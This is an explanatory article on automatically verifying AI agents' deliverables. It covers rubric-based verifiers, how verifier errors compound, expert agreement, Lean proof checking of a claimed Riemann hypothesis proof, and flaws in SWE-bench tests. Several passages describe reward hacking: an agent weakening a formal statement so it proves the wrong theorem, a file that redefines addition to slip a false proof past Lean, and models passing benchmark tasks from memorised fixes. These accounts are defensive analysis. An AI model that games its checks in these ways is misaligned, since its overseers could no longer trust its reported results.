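# Automatic verification of AI agents' work when quality is hard to define

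## What it takes to check an agent's work automatically

An AI agent is a model, now usually a language model, that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a file system, a web browser or a compiler. Its deliverable is the work it hands over at the end, such as a proof, a change to a program, a spreadsheet, a research report or a piece of prose. A verifier is a program or model that decides whether the deliverable is good. Researchers also call it a "grader", "judge" or "evaluator".

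Verifiers matter because an agent can often fix its own work once it knows what is wrong. In mathematics and programming, that information is easy to get. A proof checker checks a formal proof line by line, a test suite runs the code, and either one shows where the failure is. No program can determine this way whether a memo will persuade its reader or whether an analysis is sound. People still build verifiers for such work from checklists, comparisons and models that imitate an expert's judgement. These verifiers make mistakes, and much of the work in this field is finding out how many and what kind.

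### A repair loop, round by round

In a repair loop, an agent produces work, a verifier reports faults, and the agent revises. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a guide from the AI company Anthropic, includes the log of one such loop. The agent had to write a one-page brief on the economics of public fast charging for electric cars in the United States, covering seven topics. It could cite at most six sources and had to copy a short quotation from each, character for character. A second model, the verifier, had the same tools as the writer and saw the finished brief but none of the writer's reasoning.

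The verifier worked from a rubric, a list of criteria in ordinary language, that was much more specific than the task. Where the task mentioned "demand charges" (fees that depend on peak power draw), the rubric required a figure in dollars per kilowatt or a share of operating cost. For the economics of a named operator, it required the net profit or loss from that company's latest annual or quarterly report, with a citation to the filing itself. The verifier also had to open the address of every source, find the quotation on the page, and decide whether it supported the claim.

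The first draft met five of the seven items. It described demand charges without giving a number, and it took the net loss of the operator EVgo from a news site. The writer added a figure of $20 per kilowatt and cited a document from the US securities regulator's website for the loss. The verifier rejected that document because it was a press release that EVgo had filed as an exhibit, so the score rose only to six of seven. On the third pass, the writer cited the annual filing and the brief passed. The run took about 13 minutes.

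None of the seven rubric items covers whether the brief reaches a sensible conclusion about fast charging, and the loop fixed only what the rubric listed. The method does seem to help within that limit. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that it raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems, though Anthropic was testing its own product.

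How well a verifier works depends heavily on the wording of its rubric. Nowicki and Bhat warn that a verifier will approve everything by default. A verifier told to check that a brief "covers" demand charges can skim the text, see a paragraph on the subject and pass it, but if it is told to find the dollar figure, it has to produce evidence. They would rather make the verifier too strict than too lenient, because excess strictness adds one more round, while excess leniency ends the loop with the bad version in place.

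### Four uses for a verdict

A verifier that gives feedback for revision has to do more than accept or reject the work. The writer would not have known from a rejection alone which filing to look for.

A developer can instead have an agent make many attempts at the same task and let the verifier choose one. The verifier doesn't have to explain its choice or score each attempt on an absolute scale, as long as it ranks them correctly. Choosing the right attempt is still hard. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined a small language model's answers to MATH, a collection of competition problems. With enough samples, at least one answer was correct for 98% of the problems, but the model's most frequent answer was correct for only about 43%.

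The verifier can also block poor work before it is delivered. Spiral, a writing service that Anthropic describes as one of its customers, scores each draft against its editorial principles and the user's voice, and returns only the drafts that score high enough. This use requires an absolute standard, so that the verifier rejects even the best draft when all of them are poor.

Finally, a verdict can serve as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and each attempt receives a numerical score, the reward. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. An error in the verifier does more damage here than in a single loop, because training repeats the error many times and the model may learn to exploit it. Raising the score without improving what it is meant to measure is called reward hacking.

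### Kinds of verifier

A formal check is a program that reaches its verdict by fixed rules, such as a proof checker or a test suite. It is fast and usually gives the same answer twice, but somebody has to write the rules, and they can be wrong. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write checking programs for 222 agent tasks and ran each program on hidden solutions, some valid, some faulty and some built to trick it. Depending on the model, the programs accepted between 21% and 70% of the valid solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of the invalid ones. In one task, where a customer wanted to close a credit card, the program failed all nine valid solutions because its list of allowed operations left out a harmless look-up. The high rejection rates also overstate how well the programs detect invalid work. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed,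 at least 88% of the wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task.

A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, that are each marked "met" or "unmet". Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for the loop described above, recommends criteria such as "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "The data looks good". This advice is sensible but hard to follow. The same documentation's sample rubric for valuing a company requires growth assumptions to be "explicitly stated and reasonable". Anyone can check whether an assumption is stated, but the grader still has to decide what counts as reasonable, which the rubric was meant to settle.

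Pairwise comparison doesn't require criteria. The judge sees two deliverables for the same task and picks the better one. This produces a ranking but doesn't show whether any deliverable is good enough, because the judge picks a winner even when both are bad.

A learned reviewer is a language model, trained or prompted to judge work as an expert would. It can apply a rubric, compare two deliverables or just give a mark, so it overlaps with the methods above. In the charging example, a learned reviewer applied a rubric. Learned reviewers can accept bad work or reject good work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifiers in training, cites one language model with a false acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false rejection rate of 16.2% on a set of mathematics problems. Another had a false acceptance rate of only 2.0% but rejected 39.2% of the correct answers.

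### What the two errors do to the result

Passing bad work is false acceptance, and failing good work is false rejection. They have very different effects, as a small example makes plain.

Suppose 30% of an agent's attempts are good, and the verifier passes 90% of good attempts and 20% of bad ones. Out of 100 attempts, 27 of the 30 good ones pass, and so do 14 of the 70 bad ones. So 41 attempts pass, and 27 of those, or 66%, are good.

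That is a big improvement on 30%. It is tempting to think that retrying until something passes will improve it further. If the attempts are independent, it won't. A tenth attempt that passes has the same 66% chance of being good as a first attempt that passes. Iyengar gives the exact formula. Let *a* be the share of attempts that are both good and accepted (here 0.27) and *s* the share that are accepted at all (0.41). If the system makes *N* attempts and submits one of the accepted ones at random, the chance that it submits good work is

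(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

This comes to 27% for one attempt and 61% for five, and it never exceeds *a*/*s* = 66%. Ten attempts will include at least one good one 97% of the time, but the verifier cannot distinguish it from bad ones that also pass. Retries only make it more likely that something passes. They also cost money, since an agent that retries until it passes needs 1/*s* attempts on average. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact law for the tradeoff between accepted errors and the cost of retries.

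To get past 66% one has to change the verifier, and it matters a great deal which error one reduces.

| Good work passed | Bad work passed | Attempts that pass | Passed work that is good | Average attempts until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 41% | 66% | 2.4 |
| 100% | 20% | 44% | 68% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 1% | 28% | 97% | 3.6 |

Eliminating false rejection gains two points, while cutting false acceptance from 20% to 1% gains 31 points but adds about one attempt per delivery.

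The 66% also depends on how often the agent does good work. If only 5% of attempts are good, only 19% of the work the original verifier passes is good. Verifiers that look for rare faults have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools for spotting invented citations, calculates that when 2% of citations are bad, only about 16% of those flagged by even the best single verifier are bad. A person checking the flags would spend most of their time on citations that were fine.

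All of this assumed that attempts are independent and tasks are equally difficult, which isn't true of real tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 55% of attempts good, and half are hard, with 5% good. The average is still 30%. If the agent retries until every task has a pass, 85% of the easy deliverables are good but only 19% of the hard ones, or 52% overall. This is worse than the earlier 66% because retrying forces a delivery on hard tasks, where most of what passes is bad. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in code checked by human-written tests. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, false acceptances were more likely on the harder ones left over, and when false acceptances were penalized, further attempts soon did more harm than good.

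Adding more judges does not always help. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote among such judges can make accepted work less reliable. This happens exactly when the vote multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances. Real judges met this condition on the mathematics benchmark but not on a set of hard science questions.

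### Agreement among experts

Computing any of these rates requires knowing which attempts were good. This is easy for a formal proof, but for a memo the only reference is an expert's verdict, and a second expert may disagree. Inter-rater agreement, the extent to which experts reach the same verdict on the same work, is therefore the natural standard for judging a verifier.

The raw percentage of agreement misleads, because two people who pass most things will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* sets it out, the formula is

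κ = (*P*o − *P*e) / (1 − *P*e),

where *P*o is the observed agreement and *P*e the agreement to expect by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Suppose two editors each judge 100 memos. Both accept 60, both reject 20, and they split on the other 20, ten each way, so they agree on 80%. Each editor accepts 70% overall, so by chance they would both accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and both reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The agreement expected by chance, *P*e, is therefore 58%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. That counts as "moderate" on a widely used scale, where the moderate band runs from 0.41 to 0.60. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* applies this scale to surgeons reading scans, but notes that its bands are arbitrary.

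A verifier that passed all 100 memos would agree with either editor 70% of the time but have a kappa of 0. A verifier that reached a kappa of 0.5 with each editor would match their judgments about as well as a second editor would, and it is unclear what requiring 0.9 would mean.

Kappa depends partly on how common good work is. Suppose the editors both accept 80 memos, never both reject one, and split on 20 as before. They still agree on 80%, but chance agreement is now 82%, so kappa falls to −0.11. This makes kappas from two studies hard to compare if good work was common in one and rare in the other.

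### Standards that resist statement

Asking the editors to write down what they are looking for will probably solve only part of the problem, for reasons found in two older arguments that are not about AI.

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts from the observation that we know things we cannot put into words. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, and can ride well even if her theory of how she does it is wrong. We also recognise a familiar face at a glance, though any description we could give would fit millions of other people. Polanyi mentions that the British police had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, and that the result was still only one clue among others. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but the lists are useless to them until they have practised at the bedside.

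He explains this by distinguishing two ways of knowing things. We attend to a whole, such as a face or a disease, by relying on its details, and we can't rely on a detail and attend to it at the same time. If you say the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound, it stops seeming to mean anything. An expert who lists the features of a good memo has had to stop reading it as a memo, and may leave out some of what guided the reading.

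Polanyi says that taking a whole apart deepens our understanding of it, provided that we put it back together afterwards. His argument also leaves open the possibility that a machine could learn to judge work as an expert does. Students learn this from cases, under a teacher, and a reviewer model trained on thousands of expert verdicts also learns from cases. Only testing can show whether the model picks up on the right clues.

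The other argument comes from university marking. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, D. Royce Sadler (2009) criticises the practice of scoring essays and projects against a fixed list of criteria and adding up the results. Markers told him, or recognised when he described it, that they actually form a view of the whole and fill in the criteria afterwards. Sometimes a piece is brilliant without excelling on every criterion, or mediocre despite doing well on all of them. Sometimes the deciding quality isn't on the list at all. Two markers may also agree on the grade while disagreeing about the criteria, which is a problem if the criteria are supposed to explain the grade, and a bigger one if a writer is supposed to use them to revise.

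Sadler calls the underlying defect indeterminacy, meaning that the list of criteria and the rule for combining scores cannot by themselves always produce the right grade. He distinguishes this from vagueness, which more information could fix. Any list includes only some of the relevant criteria. Rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12, while a collection he assembled from published lists had over 50 and was still incomplete. Citing Polanyi, he adds that some criteria are hard to put into words. Adding up scores lets polish make up for a failure to address the question, which a sensible marker would never allow. It also ignores how criteria interact, and even six criteria form 15 pairs that could do so.

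He proposes a test that also applies directly to verifiers. A list of criteria is sufficient only if nobody can find or construct either an outstanding work that falls short on some criterion or a work that is strong on every criterion but isn't good. An agent in training in effect searches for works of the second kind.

Sadler relies on conversations with colleagues and an analysis of the method, and does not count how often the anomalies occur. He also exempts tasks where the criteria cover everything that quality means, such as a technical design that only has to be correct, efficient and robust. He criticizes using a single list for every essay in a course, whereas the rubric for the charging brief was written for one task, so surprises are less likely. He accepts that judging the whole can be unreliable, because markers drift as they tire and give an ordinary essay a lower mark after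 a run of excellent ones. Pairwise comparison avoids the problem of the incomplete list, but the judge is still judging the whole, so these weaknesses still apply.

### Where checking is easier than doing

The best-known claim about why verification matters for AI progress is the "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025). It holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking every factual statement in an essay may take longer than writing it.

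Preparation can change how hard a task is to check relative to how hard it is to do. An answer key makes a hard competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests does the same for code. Somebody writes the key or the tests once, and every later check takes little effort. Writing a rubric is an attempt to make later checks easier in the same way.

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks anyone has proposed, and that these were easy to verify. This shows fast progress on checkable tasks but is little evidence of how much slower progress is elsewhere because, as he says, a benchmark that was hard to verify would have struggled to become popular. His explanation, that models learn most when training can take many steps and each step provides a clear signal, is more persuasive.

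The law also assumes that a task is verifiable, for which Wei lists five properties. Three concern convenience: checks are quick, many can run at once, and they can rank solutions by degree. The other two are that "everyone agrees what good solutions are" and that the verdict tracks quality closely. Both hold easily for a sudoku. For the editors' memos, a kappa of 0.52 puts the agreement in doubt even before a verifier is built, and more computing power will not create agreement.

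## A proof checked line by line: the Riemann hypothesis in Lean

Formal proofs meet Wei's conditions about as well as anything an agent can deliver. Mathematicians began using them before AI was much help, because some proofs had become too long for referees to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and were "99% sure" it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales worked from 2003 to 2014 on a version that a computer could check.

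*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, because there are too many steps for a person. Much of this work now uses Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft in 2013.

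### How Lean accepts or rejects a proof

De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a lecture on the language, uses an example small enough to follow in full. It begins with a definition and a claim:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

example : odd 3 := ⟨2, by decide⟩
```

The code defines a number *n* as odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some *k*. In the last line, the author claims that 3 is odd. The proof, which follows `:=`, must give a suitable *k* and show that the equation holds. Here the author proposes 2 and leaves the equation to `decide`, a command that settles simple questions by calculation.

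This attempt fails, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. Lean marks the spot and reports that `decide` has proved the proposition `3 = 2 * 2 + 1` to be false. The message identifies the step that failed and the equation that doesn't hold, so the repair is easy:

```
example : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

Lean accepts this version. It treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof is the same kind of task as checking that a program never uses text where it needs a number.

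Lean's elaborator, a large program, translates what the author wrote, including any shortcuts, into a long proof in a minimal language. Lean's kernel, a much smaller program, then checks that proof step by step. If the elaborator makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result, so a user only has to trust the kernel.

Error messages can also expose gaps in published research. When the mathematician Terence Tao put one of his own papers into Lean, a command for proving inequalities got stuck on a step that needed *n* − 3 to be greater than 0. Tao had only assumed that *n* was greater than 2, so *n* − 3 could be 0. He added a footnote to the paper.

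### Agents that write proofs

Retrying is far more useful with a proof checker than in the earlier example, where false acceptances capped the share of good work at 66%. If the same agent had a verifier that passed no bad work, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of ten attempts passed, and any that passed would be good. An agent working in Lean can keep using computing power until a proof passes, with little risk of a false acceptance.

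Lean also gives an agent more useful information than a bare rejection. De Moura finds that AI agents use Lean's messages more systematically than human users do, and that they report problems in forms such as "tactic X fails on pattern Y because Z". A tactic is a command such as `decide`. Over one weekend, ten agents built a small programming language for him in about 7,400 lines of Lean, with 52 theorems about its behaviour and no gaps in the proofs. He wrote none of the code, but when one agent got stuck, he got it working again by telling it to read the documentation.

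The results have improved quickly. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad using Lean, and Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold in 2025. In May 2026 Logical Intelligence (2026) announced that its agent Aleph had solved 668 of the 672 problems (99.4%) in PutnamBench, a set of formal problems from a competition for North American undergraduates. The company said its closest rival had solved 86%.

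Agents have since taken on much larger jobs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and AI did the work in 11 days, according to an interview with de Moura in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that the company Axiom Math announced in November 2026 that its agents had translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of roughly 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. These figures cover finished proofs and don't show how much the agents gained from reading error messages and how much from trying more often.

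### Checking 17 million lines

The zeta function is a function of complex numbers, and its zeros, the inputs where it equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part ½.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The work took about six weeks. Alpöge chose the direction, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and acknowledged that the proof uses methods outside his own field that he doesn't fully understand. He estimated that the argument would take more than 250,000 pages in prose. He published it in Lean instead, as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, or modules.

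Eight days earlier, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any proof called "verified in Lean". Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? The people who checked Alpöge's proof worked through all four. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his checks, which HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* describes in some detail.

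Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules without an error. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of other people did the same and got the same output file. A separate rebuild on a machine with no network connection matched it exactly, across more than 61.5 billion bytes. These matches rule out a corrupted download or a tampered machine, but an author can still write code that compiles and proves something other than the Riemann hypothesis.

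Alpöge used the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics, rather than writing his own. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described it as part of a project on the zeta function and related functions. Under this statement, if the zeta function is zero at a number *s* other than 1, then *s* is one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, or its real part is ½. The exception for 1 is harmless because the zeta function has no value there. Mathlib assigns it one only because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere. A person checking the statement has to understand details like this.

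The correct statement in the library is useful only if the final theorem proves that same statement, and a difference is surprisingly easy to disguise. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) points out that a short file can change what the plus sign means, after which Lean accepts a proof that 1 + 0 = 0 and displays the theorem with no sign of the change. The kernel is right to accept the proof, because the theorem is true of the altered plus sign.

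Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, guards against this. Whoever poses the problem writes a trusted file with the statement and a gap where the proof should go, and comparator checks that the submitted library proves exactly that statement. Two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves its five main theorems as stated. These include the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are related to the zeta function, but not for wider families of *L*-functions.

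An author can also assume what needs proving, because Lean lets a file declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom. Lean also accepts the placeholder `sorry` in place of a missing proof, so that an unfinished file still compiles. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list includes `sorry` if the proof uses it. Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms: logically equivalent statements are equal, an element can be chosen from anything non-empty, and equivalent objects can be treated as the same.

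The remaining worry is a bug in the kernel itself. According to de Moura, whom skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a bug let the official kernel accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026, and an outdated version of another checker, nanoda, accepted it too because of an unrelated bug. Separately written checkers are unlikely to share a bug by accident, but this case shows that a single file can exploit a different bug in each, which is more worrying when a capable AI writes the file.

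Nanoda, a checker written in Rust, accepted Alpöge's proof in just under 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, took a little over three. Lean4lean also accepted every module, although five initially hit a limit on the number of steps and passed only after Sutherland raised it. The strongest evidence probably comes from con-leche and another checker, con-ron. Both come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to the communities' joint statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Agreement among several unrelated programs makes it unlikely that they all accepted a flawed proof by accident, and a proof of soundness also protects against deliberate attempts to fool the checker.

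Lean is a programming language, so compiling a file can run programs that its author put there, and a malicious program could interfere with the checks. The checkers therefore worked on an export of about 61.6 gigabytes that contains the definitions and proof steps as plain data, with nothing that could run.

On 21 November, a day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct, and declared "full confidence" in the result. Sutherland was still working the next day. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* describes the log as of 16:10 UTC on 22 November, when some complete replays were unfinished. Two of these used the official kernel, but ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* notes that this kernel had already accepted every module separately. No completed check had found a fault, and Sutherland put the chance that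 something was wrong at "approximately zero".

### The right theorem

The kernel cannot check whether a statement means what it is supposed to mean. In an example from de Moura's lecture, an AI rewrote zlib, a compression library, in Lean and proved that compressing data smaller than one gibibyte (1,024³ bytes) and then decompressing it returns the original. De Moura presents this as a proof that the code is correct "for every possible input", but a "compressor" and decompressor that both left their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. The AI's version had also passed zlib's test suite, so there is no reason to think it is a sham of this kind.

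De Moura accepts the general point. He expects AI to write proofs, code and even draft specifications, but thinks a person will still have to read the formal statement and confirm it is what they meant. That is a small task for the Riemann hypothesis. The statement fits on one line, and the specialists who wrote it did so before anyone had a proof and had no incentive to make it easy to prove.

A new theorem or piece of software rarely comes with a statement already written in Lean. Someone has to translate the claim, and increasingly an AI does it. Naskręcki (2026), in *VIASM Mini-Course · Hanoi 2026 · Lecture 6*, separates this translation from the search for a proof. Lean's kernel can reject bad proofs, but a mistranslated statement can still be valid Lean, so the kernel can accept a proof of the wrong theorem. If the same agent writes both the statement and the proof, it can make its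 task easier by weakening the statement, which would be reward hacking that no proof checker can catch.

A correct Lean proof may not verify the argument in the paper published with it. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, as a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed a month later that the two did not correspond. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem but that the paper contains something else. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone who trusted the paper's argument because of the Lean proof was therefore relying on reasoning that Lean had not checked.

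### A proof nobody has read

Nobody has read Alpöge's proof from beginning to end. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human yet understands it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard's complaint that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They want to reserve the word "proof" for something that people can share, follow and gain insight from. Accepting their definition doesn't require doubting the theorem. Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann* points out that hundreds of theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis. Those that depended on nothing else unproved now hold outright, whether or not anybody understands why. But the Lean code doesn't yet give mathematicians a method they can use on the next problem. If that is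 most of what they want from a proof, the kernel measures only a small part of its quality.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied the argument and convinced himself. That standard seems too strict for most purposes, since people routinely rely on instruments without redoing their measurements, but it is a fair description of what a mathematician loses by accepting a result without studying the argument.

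Mathematicians may come to understand a proof only after it has been verified. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft to help colleagues follow the methods in Alpöge's proof, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Long AI proofs can also have short versions. In October OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Tao has argued that mathematicians should give more credit for this kind of work, and less for being first, so that a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof".

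An agent could help with that too, but it would need a verifier that can tell a good explanation from a bad one. The nonprofit Lean FRO, which develops Lean, already uses AI reviewers alongside the kernel in a project called Tau Ceti. Mathematicians choose the targets, AI agents write the proofs in Lean, and the reviewers judge every contribution against published rubrics before it can enter the library.

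## Code checked by tests: SWE-bench

Programmers check most software with tests rather than proofs. Tests are short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They cover only the inputs somebody thought to include, whereas a Lean proof covers every case its theorem mentions.

### From a past fix to a task

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. In these projects, a user describes a bug in a note called an issue. A programmer then proposes a change to the code, called a patch, by opening a pull request. The project's maintainers review the request and, if they are satisfied, merge the patch into the project.

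Each task in the benchmark starts from the code as it stood just before a past fix. The agent gets that code and the text of the issue, and has to write its own patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of hidden tests, all of which the patch must pass. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. Those in the second pass both before and after the original fix, so they catch patches that break something else.

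An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a project contains this function for finding the median of a list:

```
def median(values):
    s = sorted(values)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

The function sorts the numbers and returns the middle one. A list of even length has no middle number, so the median should be the average of the two nearest the middle. A user reports that `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` returns 3 when it should return 2.5. The hidden tests check that this call now gives 2.5, and that `median([5, 1, 3])` still gives 3. An agent submits this:

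```
def median(values):
    s = sorted(values)
    if len(s) % 2 == 0:
        return sum(s) / len(s)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

The patch passes both tests but is wrong. For lists of even length it returns the mean of all the numbers, which happens to equal the median for 1, 2, 3 and 4. For 1, 2, 3 and 10 it returns 4, but the median is still 2.5. A test on that list would have caught the mistake, but no set of tests can cover every possible list.

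This method works for any project with a good record of fixes and tests. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes 65 tasks that the data company made from its private code, mostly in Java and C++. Each task's tests had to fail on the old code and pass with the real fix. The best agent solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three attempts.

### Repairing code from test failures

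The hidden tests run only after the agent has finished, so it can't use them to fix its work. It has to rely on the project's existing tests and any it writes itself. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical set of instructions. The agent should find the relevant code, write a script that reproduces the bug, and run it to confirm the error. It should then edit the code, rerun the script and consider unusual cases. When it submits, it gets back a list of its changes and a reminder to rerun the script if it has edited anything since last running it.

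Suppose the agent working on `median` also tests the list 1, 2, 3, 10. Pytest, a common testing tool for Python, would report:

```
E   assert 4.0 == 2.5
E    +  where 4.0 = median([1, 2, 3, 10])
```

This message shows the input, the wrong answer and the right one. The agent can follow the four input numbers through the function, notice that the sum includes the 1 and the 10, and average only the middle two. The message is about as useful as one from Lean, but the agent had to think of the test and work out the right answer itself. An agent that wrongly believes the median of an even-length list is its mean will write the same mistake into its tests.

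It is hard to tell how much running such checks contributes. @IT's *ClaudeとGemini「AIコーディング解決率はほぼ同じ」 でも“解き方”に表れた正反対の「性格」* describes a study in which JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, followed agents through 523 tasks. GPT-5.5 was the only model that always ran checks, and it solved the most tasks, 51.5%. But Claude Opus 4.7 solved 51.1% even though it didn't check its finished changes in 123 runs. It solved the task in 68 of those runs (55%), compared with 50% of the rest. Perhaps it skipped the checks mainly on easy tasks.

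JetBrains also looked at the 216 tasks that both Opus and Gemini 3.5 Flash failed. Opus and Gemini each at least partly identified the cause of the bug in more than 85% of these tasks, according to the model that reviewed the runs. But their fixes were incomplete. Some, for example, corrected one code path and missed another. A well-chosen test would expose many faults like that, so agents could probably still improve a lot by writing better tests.

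### Tests that reject correct patches

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then used it widely to report progress. By early 2026 that progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the slowdown came from the models or the tasks.

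OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The audit found that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had flaws in the tests or the description serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

In 49 of them, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required details of one particular solution. One issue was a request to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, but the issue never mentions that name. A patch that does the job with a differently named function fails with an import error before the tests can check its behavior.

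In another 26 problems, the tests were too wide, checking for behaviour that the description left out. For example, one task came from a pull request that fixed three bugs in a function from SymPy, a mathematics library. The task describes only one of the bugs, but its tests cover all three, so models often failed after fixing only the bug described. The last 7 problems had other flaws.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, and the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover 362 of the 500 problems. Even this minimum is well above the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% could gain at most 2.7 percentage points.

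Models did pass some of them, apparently because they remembered the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, which involved the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from around Django 4.1. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some tasks. Remembering the original fix helps especially when tests are narrow, because the model knows which names to use. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same.

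OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI, as a replacement. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes precautions against these problems: experts wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements for every task, and people checked that the tests were relevant. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of the 731 public tasks, which found many broken despite the precautions. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a panel of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description specified one space but the hidden test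 required two.

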